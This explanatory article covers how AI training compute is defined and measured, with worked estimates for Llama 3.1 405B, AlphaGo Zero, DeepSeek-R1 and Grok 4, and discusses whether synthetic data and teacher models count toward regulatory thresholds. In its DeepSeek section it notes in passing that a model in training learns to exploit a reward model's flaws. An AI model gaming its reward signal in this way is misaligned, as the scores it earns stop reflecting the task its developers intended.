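# How AI training compute is defined and measured, and whether synthetic data and teacher models count

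## What training compute is, and what could be counted in it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into producing an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. The largest language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). Forecasters use training compute to track how fast AI is advancing, and lawmakers in the European Union and the United States use it to decide which models fall under special rules.

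A model's training compute depends on which computations are counted. Some of the computations a company runs while building a model change the model directly, some only prepare material for it, and some produce nothing the company uses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that researchers have not agreed on which of these belong in the total.

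### Operations, speeds and stages

A language model computes its output by combining an input with a large collection of numbers called parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, a calculation called the forward pass. The training program then compares the prediction with the real token and, in the backward pass, works back through the model to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error. A forward pass takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and a backward pass roughly 4. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, while generating text takes about 2 because it needs only forward passes. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters in that part, called active parameters, are counted.

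FLOP measure work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure speed. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format, so 10,000 of them at full speed would perform 10^25 FLOP in just under twelve days. Real training runs reach only 20 to 60 per cent of peak speed, a share called utilisation. At 40 per cent, the same job takes about a month. Some rules use speed instead of work. A US executive order of 2023, no longer in force, required cloud companies to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast networking, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A cluster of that speed could in theory perform 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours.

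Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Post-training covers later changes to the model's parameters, and includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

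Any of these stages can use synthetic data, which is training data that an AI model produces. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher wrote or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Sources define distillation differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as the special case of synthetic data in which a stronger model generates the data. A 2025 article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, uses the term only for learning from a teacher's numerical outputs and classifies learning from its text as synthetic data. The choice of definition can change the compute total, since Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable text but include a teacher's forward passes when it supplies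 probabilities.

### Why anyone counts

Erben and colleagues give four reasons for using compute as a measure. It tracks capability, developers can estimate it before they train or release a model, and outsiders can in principle check it without seeing the model's inner workings. It also tracks cost, so a rule based on FLOP mainly affects the richest companies.

Scaling laws link training compute to capability, since they show that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its training compute rises. The training compute of notable models also grew at a regular pace, rising four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and OpenAI multiplied its own by around 100 with each whole-numbered GPT generation until GPT-5 broke the pattern, as Epoch AI notes. Forecasters extrapolate from these trends, using estimates of how much compute a company will be able to buy in two years to get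 some idea of the model it will be able to build.

Laws also use training compute as a proxy for capability. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its developer takes on extra duties. In 2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that threshold. Several US policy texts set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites one example, a 2025 rule on exporting model weights that has since been rescinded. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify limits above which they would prohibit training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. One also sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, and enforcing it would require first deciding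 where post-training begins.

These reasons are weaker than they were. The article from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when legislators drafted the EU AI Act, and at that time more pre-training fairly reliably produced a better model. Developers have since introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o, after additional training that probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. This comparison assumes that o1 started from GPT-4o, which is the article's best guess and which OpenAI has not confirmed, and o1 also had more time to think. Checking by outsiders remains mostly theoretical. Regulators rely on figures that developers report themselves,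 and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical mechanism for verifying them in any of the jurisdictions it examined.

Other measures also have gaps. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict unseen text. Perplexity reflects improvements in pre-training methods that a FLOP count misses. But a developer can measure it only on a model that already exists, and Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

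### Six layers of cost

The computations behind a model fall into six layers, running from those closest to its parameters to those furthest away:

1. Pre-training: the forward and backward passes over the main body of text.
2. Post-training updates: the forward and backward passes of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
3. Data the model generates for its own training: the forward passes in which it writes practice answers or plays against itself.
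4. Data or probabilities from another model: the forward passes of a teacher or a grader, including outputs that the developer later discards.
5. The training of that other model.
6. Experiments and failed runs: tests, small-scale trials and abandoned versions whose parameters are not in the released model.

Estimates of training compute can differ in which uses of compute they include. Epoch AI's own estimates include pre-training and post-training but leave out ancillary uses such as synthetic data generation.

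The stopping point matters more for some models than for others. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues make an educated guess that fine-tuning on examples added about 1 per cent to the compute used in pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, they estimate that post-training took roughly 20 per cent of the compute budget.

In reinforcement learning, the model first generates the data for its post-training updates by attempting each problem, often many times. An estimate that multiplies parameters by the tokens used for updates can miss attempts that the developer discarded, but a record of chip use includes them, along with everything else that ran on the same chips.

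Generating training data with another model can take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it came to about 25 per cent of pre-training compute, according to the article from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. In *RODS* (2026), a method for training models to use software tools, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote exercises for a 4-billion-parameter student while the student trained. Writing and training each used eight chips for 56 hours, or 448 chip-hours. *RODS* says the writing took fewer FLOP because it involved no backward passes. It may well have taken fewer, since chips usually run at lower utilisation when generating text, but the lack of backward passes does not establish this. The larger model needs about 64 billion FLOP to write a token, while the student needs about 24 billion to train on one. In general, a teacher with more than three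 times the student's active parameters uses more compute to write a token than the student uses to train on it once.

Graders belong in the same layer. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes 32 chips that ran a grading model throughout each reinforcement learning stage and counts them as a separate part of its training compute. Developers who rent a closed teacher model over the internet see only the price, so they can't count the chips it runs on. *SERA* (2026) gives a cost of about $0.52 per worked programming exercise with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the teacher.

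Including the teacher's own training can greatly increase a student model's total. According to Epoch AI's summary, DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 per cent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, using 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. With BERT's training included, the figure is 103 per cent, about 34 times as much, without counting the forward passes that BERT ran for its student. Casper and colleagues call leaving out the teacher's training the "distillation loophole", because a developer could train a large model, distil it into a small one and report only the small one's training. But BERT had many other uses, and adding all of its training compute to every student's total would count the same operations more than once. A count that includes teachers therefore needs an attribution rule, which sets how much of the shared compute is assigned to each model.

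Outsiders know least about the layer made up of experiments and failed runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs behind released models took between a tenth and a quarter of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of FLOP is probably smaller than their share of spending. Developers could report this layer, and academic papers sometimes do. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks down its 61,000 chip-hours, including about 1,000 for failed runs, calibration and pilots, and lists another 3,500 for generating data. The outer layers may also grow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projects that the leading AI company will devote 35 per cent of its compute to experiments,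 20 per cent to synthetic data and about 20 per cent to training runs.

### Three questions behind the count

No count is correct for every purpose, because people who ask for a model's training compute want to know different things.

A regulator worried about dangerous abilities wants to know what produced the model's capability. That includes every computation whose results reached the parameters, whether directly or through data, so it includes the teacher's computation. It mostly excludes experiments, which Erben and colleagues liken to earlier research that also informs a model but that nobody counts. This question is the hardest to answer in FLOP, since nobody has a reliable way to convert a teacher's training compute into an amount of ability in the student.

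Someone who wants to know how quickly rivals could catch up needs to count the compute required to reproduce the model. This count again excludes experiments, this time because rivals can learn from others which ideas worked. It also excludes the teacher's training if rivals can download the teacher or buy its outputs.

If an investor wants to know what the developer spent, experiments and failed runs count in full, and a teacher model's training counts only if the developer paid for it. Company accounts rarely show this amount separately. For example, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but that total covers the whole company, not a single model.

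| Layer | What produced the capability | Cost to reproduce | What the developer spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes, unless a comparable base model is free | Yes |
| Post-training updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data the model generates for itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data or probabilities from another model | Yes | Yes, unless the data are public | If the developer ran the model or paid for access |
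| Training of that other model | Yes, in a disputed share | Only if no suitable teacher is available | Only if the developer trained it |
| Experiments and failed runs | Indirectly at most | Mostly no | Yes |

The three answers differ for MiniMax, a Chinese company that went public in January 2026. Its listing documents report $141 million of spending on research and development compute for the year to September 2025. Denain and Wu estimate, with wide error bars, that the final runs of the models it released in 2025 took 22.6 per cent of that, or about $32 million. A rival who already knew how to train the models might repeat the runs for about that much. Neither sum covers everything that produced the models' capability. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models in a distillation campaign. If MiniMax trained on them, part of its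 models' capability comes from Claude's training, which Anthropic paid for. A rival would then also need those exchanges, or another teacher as good, and the $32 million does not include the price of either.

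## Llama 3.1 405B: measuring one training run in two ways

Pre-training is the simplest layer to count, but outsiders can rarely check even that, because most developers no longer publish the size of their models or how much text they train them on. Meta published both for Llama 3.1 405B, which ranked third among the 67 models on Epoch AI's capability index when it was released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, puts the model's pre-training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone can recompute that total from the model's design or estimate it from how long the chips ran, and the two results differ by about a fifth.

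### Counting from the architecture

The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token follows from how a model computes. In the forward pass, it multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass does two calculations of the same size, one to find how each parameter affects the error and one to carry the error signal back to the layer before, which makes 4. For a whole training run,

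C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Text that the model reads more than once counts each time. One example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. The technical report also mentions a model with 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, which the scaling laws predicted would be the best use of the compute budget.

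Most of the operations the formula leaves out are too small to matter, but attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it, can be large. The compute attention takes depends on the context length s, the number of tokens the model processes at once, and the model's width d, the number of values representing each token inside the model. In each layer, attention takes about 2 × s × d FLOP per token in the forward pass and 6 × s × d with the backward pass included. A standard layer has about 12 × d² parameters, for which the formula gives 72 × d² FLOP per token. Attention therefore adds a fraction of roughly s ÷ (12d) to the formula's total.

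Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. Meta trained it mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, for which attention adds about 4 per cent. Over about the last 800 billion tokens, Meta lengthened the context in stages to 131,072 tokens, where attention adds 67 per cent. Counting all 800 billion tokens at that full length gives a total of about 4.07 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report almost the same result, 4.06 × 10^25, from a more detailed count. The simple formula is therefore about 7 per cent too low for this model.

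### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. The card's larger figure, 39.3 million, also covers two smaller models. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format, so at full speed those 30.84 million hours would amount to 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta reports utilisation for three set-ups, and the total depends on which one is applied to the whole run.

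| Chips | Sequence length (tokens) | Utilisation | Total for 30.84 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 43% | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 41% | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 38% | 4.2 × 10^25 |

The 41 per cent figure probably applies to most of the run, since Meta used up to 16,384 chips and mostly short sequences. Using this figure gives a compute total 19 per cent above the architecture-based estimate.

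On 16,384 chips, 30.84 million chip-hours is 78 days. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta reports for this set-up, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take 67 days, so about eleven days still need explaining.

Attention accounts for some of the eleven days, but how many depends on which pairs of tokens are counted. The model compares each token only with earlier ones, so it needs about half of all the possible pairs in a sequence. Some counts still include every pair. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, a set of scripts for testing hardware on this model, uses a figure of 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per training sequence, which is close to what a count of every pair gives for 8,192 tokens. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, that comes to 4.13 × 10^25 FLOP, not including the extra compute for longer sequences. Attention explains about ten of the eleven days if Meta's utilisation figures also include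 every pair, and about five if they include only the necessary half.

Lost time may account for more of the eleven days. During 54 days of the run, Meta's team recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, most of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The team says only that the chips spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, which would allow for up to eight lost days. Erben and colleagues cite a much lower estimate, in which the failures reduced utilisation by about 1 per cent. The published hours may also include post-training, which the 3.8 × 10^25 figure leaves out. Together, these causes can easily account for all eleven days, but Meta has not published enough to divide the time among them.

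### How closely the two methods agree

Llama 3.1 405B is a fairly typical case. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so for some models the gap must have been a factor of two or more. They also cite an earlier study, led by one of their co-authors, in which the two estimates were within a factor of two of each other even when some inputs were guesses.

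They propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use an average. The main text of their study recommends the geometric mean (the square root of the product), while its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower number. For Llama 3.1 405B, both means come to about 4.1 × 10^25. If one estimate were ten times the other, the geometric mean would be 3.2 times the lower one and the harmonic mean 1.8 times. But with a gap that large, one of the estimates is probably wrong, and averaging would hide the mistake.

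Agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. Developers usually calculate utilisation by measuring how many tokens the chips process per second, multiplying by the FLOP each token should take given the model's architecture, and dividing by the chips' peak speed. A hardware-based estimate that uses this kind of utilisation figure therefore relies on the architecture-based formula too, and an error in the formula would affect both estimates. The hardware-based estimate still provides a check on the amount of training, because it uses recorded chip time instead of a reported number of tokens.

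When nobody has measured utilisation, the accuracy of a hardware-based estimate depends on the assumed rate. The European Commission's guidelines assume 50 per cent utilisation to estimate 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for an unnamed model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100 hours. By the architecture-based formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times the highest number in the guidelines' other examples, 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, utilisation would have been about 16 per cent. Either the chips ran far below the assumed rate or they spent much of their time on something else, such as running a larger model as a teacher.

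For Llama 3.1 405B, all the estimates lie within the 30 per cent error margin that EU guidelines allow and are around four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The choice of method could matter for a model much closer to the threshold.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation. Developers tend to regard chip counts as less secret than architectures and datasets, and a cloud company could confirm the counts. The method also works for any training technique, including ones that run a model many times per update. But it can't separate jobs running on the same chips, so it suits a broad definition of training compute better than one that excludes particular techniques. The architecture-based method can separate them, and developers can apply it to a planned run before buying chip time.

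### Choices that change the count

Attention over long contexts can account for most of a small model's training compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the simple formula to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens and gets 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on training families of language models, lists 3.85 × 10^24 for a Llama model with the same number of parameters and tokens, more than five times as much. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures are 5.4 × 10^22 and 5.3 × 10^23. The figures probably differ because the higher ones include attention over a full 131,072-token context for every training token. Calculating the 8-billion-parameter model's compute that way, counting every pair of tokens in the context, gives a result within about 1 per cent of the higher figure. Meta used a similar recipe for its small and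 large models, with long sequences only near the end of training, so the lower figure should be much closer to the compute actually used.

Such differences can decide whether a rule applies. The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a language model is general-purpose, and the two figures for Llama 3.2 1B fall on either side of it. The Commission's guidelines limit the simple formula to models that are large for their context length, defined as having significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. For 131,072 tokens, that is about 11,000 parameters, so every modern language model meets this condition. The test would make sense if it used the model's width instead of its parameter count, which may be what the drafters meant.

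Erben and colleagues and *ÜberWeb* both count only active parameters, which can make a large difference for mixture-of-experts models. Meta chose a dense design, in which every parameter is active, because it expected training to be more stable. A model of the same size that used a tenth of its parameters for each token would have taken 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same text, well below the EU threshold, and counting its total parameters would overstate its compute tenfold. The hardware-based method needs no correction for idle parameters, since they take up no computing time. It does need a correction for chips that skip zeros within small blocks of parameters, because manufacturers quote a separate peak speed for that mode.

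Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, leaving those parameters unchanged while they train the rest. When Meta added image recognition to Llama 3, it trained new components and kept the language model frozen. A frozen parameter still takes part in the forward pass, and the error signal still travels back through its layer, but the program doesn't calculate an update for it. This saves 2 of the 6 FLOP per token for each frozen parameter. Erben and colleagues give the compute per token as 4 × total parameters + 2 × trainable parameters. For example, fine-tuning a small add-on to a frozen 405-billion-parameter model takes about two thirds as much compute as fine-tuning the whole model on the same text. The saving is larger if the frozen layers come before all the trainable ones, since the backward pass can then stop before it reaches them.

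The number format changes how fast a chip works, but not how many operations training requires. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. The European Commission counts operations equally in every format. Erben and colleagues do the same, arguing that models trained with the same number of FLOP perform almost equally well whatever the format. A hardware-based estimate must therefore use the peak speed for the format the chips used, and using the wrong one can double or halve the result. If a chip trains in 16-bit and also generates text in 8-bit, the logs may not show how much time each job took. In that case, Erben and colleagues would apply the 8-bit speed to everything and accept an overestimate.

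Erben and colleagues' treatment of very low precision is less convincing, because it counts an operation that uses less energy as less than one operation. They suggest that training BitNet, a design with 1-bit parameters that replaces most multiplications with additions, could take as little as 0.16 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. They get this figure by dividing 6 by the roughly 38-fold saving in energy. Their advice in the same passage to count the operations the chips actually perform fits the equal-counting rule better.

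Hardware FLOP utilisation is higher than model FLOP utilisation when a training program repeats calculations to save memory. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs later. If they don't fit in memory, the program can discard them and calculate them again, which is called recomputation. Recomputing all of them adds a second forward pass and raises the computation from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the operations that training requires in principle, while hardware FLOP utilisation includes the repeated ones. A run with full recomputation and a hardware utilisation of 40 per cent has a model utilisation of 30 per cent, so using the higher figure would inflate the compute total by a third.

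The European Commission lets developers leave out recomputation, so they need model utilisation. Meta reports model utilisation, and its team avoided recomputation altogether for 8,192-token sequences, so the two kinds of utilisation should be nearly equal for most of the run. Chip-monitoring software usually displays a different percentage, the share of time the chip was doing any work, which can be 100 per cent even when the chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

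### Models without published figures

Most developers disclose much less than Meta did. Erben and colleagues note that few report training compute, and those that do rarely explain how they measured it. Outsiders then have to estimate it from reports about hardware and assume typical values for everything else.

A hardware-based estimate of GPT-4's training compute spans a sixfold range. Its training reportedly used about 25,000 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model with a peak speed of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months, at 20 to 60 per cent utilisation. Two months at 20 per cent gives about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and four months at 60 per cent gives about 4.7 × 10^25. The EU threshold lies between these two figures. A reliable report of the training time would narrow the range to threefold, and reliable figures for the model's size and training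 data would allow a separate architecture-based estimate.

Epoch AI leaves out synthetic data generation, so its figure for a student model excludes the compute the teacher used to write the training text. The same rule would leave out some of the compute used to develop Llama 3.1 405B. For many of the prompts in its fine-tuning data, an earlier version of the model wrote between 10 and 30 answers, and a second model chose the best. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the average fine-tuning example had about 536 tokens of context and 310 tokens of final answer. At those lengths, if a model of the same size wrote the answers, generating them would take between 1.4 and 4 times as much compute as training once on the chosen answer.

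## AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1: data a model generates for its own training

Generating the practice answers used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B probably took at most a few per cent of the model's training compute. By contrast, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, without any human games, and almost all of its training compute went into games it played against itself.

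### AlphaGo Zero: 1,600 passes for every move

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero learned. A neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of which player will win. Before each move, a search follows a promising line of play to a new position and runs the network there, repeating this 1,600 times. The moves the search explores most often are usually much stronger than the network's first choices. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search results and its estimate closer to the actual winner. The improved network is used in the next round of searches.

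Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for one move takes about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and that training on that move takes about 10^11. The search uses about 540 times as much compute because it needs 1,600 forward passes, while training on the result takes as much compute as three forward passes.

In the longer of its two runs, which lasted 40 days, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, and DeepMind updated the network 3.1 million times, using 2,048 positions each time. The updates took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. If games averaged 200 moves, the searches that chose those moves took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so counting only the updates would include about 0.2 per cent of the total.

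Even AlphaGo Zero's test games, which supplied no training data, used about 20 times as much compute as all the updates, assuming 200 moves a game. After every 1,000 updates, the new network played 400 games against the best earlier one, and it replaced that network as the source of training data only if it won more than 55 per cent of them.

### Why self-play belongs in the total

Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation toward the total if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Self-play doesn't update parameters by itself, but it meets the second condition because the positions it generates depend on how well the network currently plays. Erben and colleagues argue that these positions would be much less useful for training a different model.

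DeepMind's ratings of the finished program give another reason to count the search. The network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75 per cent chance of winning. The search found better moves than the network could find alone, and training moved some of that advantage into the network's parameters. A count without the search would therefore leave out the computation that produced the improvement.

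The argument that nobody else could use the data is weaker. Silver and colleagues trained four networks of different designs on 2 million self-play games from an earlier run to compare the designs, so the games were useful beyond the network that generated them. The compute used to generate the games still belongs in the first network's total, since that network could not have learned without them, but it is unclear whether the four later networks should also count a share of that compute.

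The test also depends on when a model generates its data, which is harder to defend. Erben and colleagues apply it to Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. Before one stage of post-training, an earlier version of the model and several outside models answered a set of prompts, and another model graded the answers. They would exclude the compute for all of this because other developers could reuse the stored answers. If the model had written its answers during reinforcement learning, the compute for writing them would count, even though it would take the same number of operations.

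### The cost of a reinforcement learning step

Language models also generate data for their own training, with far fewer passes per example than AlphaGo Zero. DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model makes a group of attempts, and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct attempt gets about +1.7 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets about −0.6 and becomes less likely.

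If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, none scores better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the scores. A developer can drop such a group, but only after using compute to generate it.

For a model with N active parameters, the costs are:

- 2N FLOP per generated token, for every attempt, including those the developer drops.
- 6N FLOP per token the model trains on.
- 2N FLOP per token for a reference model, an earlier copy of the model. The training program compares the two models' probabilities to stop the new one from drifting too far.
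- 2 FLOP per active parameter of the reward model per token, if a second model scores the attempts.

The table gives the compute per token trained on, assuming that all attempts are equally long and that the reward model is the same size as the model being trained.

| | Every attempt used | One attempt in four used |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2N | 8N |
| Updates | 6N | 6N |
| **Total for the model itself** | **8N** | **14N** |
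| Generation's share of that total | 25% | 57% |
| Reference model | 2N | 2N |
| Reward model | 2N | 8N |
| **Total with both extra models** | **12N** | **24N** |

Generation and updates take the same amount of compute when the developer trains on one attempt in three. With both extra models included, updates make up half of the total compute if the developer trains on every attempt and a quarter if it trains on one in four.

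The formula 6 × parameters × tokens fails here because it takes only one token count. If the developer trains on one attempt in four, generation and training together take 14N operations per trained token, where N is the number of parameters. Counting only the tokens trained on gives 6N, because it leaves out generation. Counting all the tokens generated gives 24N, because it includes training on attempts that the developer discarded. The formula also leaves out the reference and reward models.

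### DeepSeek-R1: an estimate and a correction

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. When R1 came out in January 2025, its technical report left out some of the settings needed to calculate the compute of its reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI reconstructed them:

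- about 8,000 updates, read from graphs in the report
- 1,024 questions per update and 64 attempts per question, taken from DeepSeek's earlier work
- 4,000 tokens per attempt on average, also read from a graph
- 8 FLOP per active parameter per token.

Multiplying these gives about 2 trillion tokens and 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly a fifth of V3's pre-training compute, close to the 20 per cent that Erben and colleagues give for post-training. Epoch AI called the numbers of questions and attempts the biggest source of uncertainty and thought the result could easily be too high by a factor of two.

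Epoch AI had assumed that the model wrote 524 million attempts, which was about a hundred times too high. A later version of DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives 32 questions per update and 16 attempts per question over 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. With Epoch AI's other assumptions unchanged, reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2 per cent of the compute used for pre-training.

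The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates, and the attempts became much longer. But even if every attempt had reached the maximum, the same calculation would give only about 2 per cent of pre-training compute, plus the extra attention computation that such long texts require.

Epoch AI's estimate of 8 FLOP per parameter may also be too low. It counts 4 for generation, twice the usual amount because V3's attention takes so much computation at these lengths, and 4 for the backward pass. It leaves out the forward pass that training normally needs because generation doesn't keep the activations, and another forward pass for the reference model. Including both would raise the total by half.

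Scoring the attempts added little to the training compute. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek used fixed rules, such as comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the program against tests. It avoided reward models for these tasks, partly because the model being trained learns to exploit a reward model's flaws and retraining the reward model takes a lot of compute.

The chip record confirms that the first estimate was too high. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips (a version of the H100 made for China) for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. At the peak speed Epoch AI assumed, those chips could have performed at most 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, less than the estimate of 6.1 × 10^23.

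This run produced R1-Zero, a preliminary model. DeepSeek then went back to the V3 base model and trained R1 from it, partly on text that R1-Zero had written. Under a strict count, R1-Zero would therefore be a separate model that supplied data. Training R1 took 41,000 chip-hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. With R1-Zero included, the total is 147,000 chip-hours, about 5.5 per cent of the 2.66 million used to pre-train V3.

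### Why chip-hours and FLOP diverge

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 4 per cent as many chip-hours as V3's pre-training but, by the estimate above, only about 0.2 per cent as many FLOP. Most of the difference comes from how language models generate text.

During training, chips can process thousands of tokens at once because the whole text already exists, but during generation the model has to finish each token before starting the next. For each new token, the chips must fetch the active parameters from memory, and fetching a parameter takes much longer than the two operations they then perform with it. Generating many attempts at once lets the chips use each fetched parameter for more tokens, but each attempt needs its own memory. Some chips can also sit idle while the last few long attempts finish.

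Epoch AI estimates that V3's pre-training ran at about 23 per cent utilisation. Calculated with the same peak speed, utilisation during R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was about 1 per cent if attempts averaged 4,000 tokens, and about 3 per cent if they averaged 10,000. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, and the R1-Zero figures fit the appendix's range better.

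Epoch AI's estimate of the running time was close, even though its estimate of the work was far off. It multiplied 8,000 updates by 4,000 tokens and assumed the model would generate 50 tokens a second, which gave seven to eight days. The run took just over eight. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of attempts generated in parallel, so a hundredfold error in that number had no effect. The match is partly luck, because DeepSeek generated the attempts for 16 updates at a time.

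A hardware-based estimate therefore needs a separate utilisation figure for reinforcement learning. Applying the pre-training figure of 23 per cent to R1-Zero's chip-hours would give about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 20 times the count based on tokens.

### Newer models

Developers have scaled up reinforcement learning since R1, but the evidence on newer models is less detailed than DeepSeek's. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, wrote after R1's release that AI companies generally still spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training.

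Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, seems to have been an exception. xAI says it ran the model's reinforcement learning on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company claimed to have used ten times as much compute on this stage as it had for Grok 3. xAI made the comparison on a slide at the launch, but Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*, points out that the slide's vertical axis had no labels and warns against treating it as precise. He also considers the possibility that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pre-training.

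If the two stages took equal chip time, reinforcement learning would account for 11 to 33 per cent of their combined FLOP, assuming 40 per cent utilisation for pre-training and Denain and Wu's 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning.

Estimates of Grok 4's total training compute can't settle the question. Epoch AI puts the total at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most for any known model, and a separate Epoch AI analysis puts the chip time at 246 million H100 hours. Together, these figures imply an average utilisation of 57 per cent if training used 16-bit format, or 29 per cent if it used 8-bit. If half of the chip time went to reinforcement learning, 57 per cent would be hard to achieve, but 29 per cent would be plausible. Epoch AI warns that both estimates rest largely on vague public statements from xAI.

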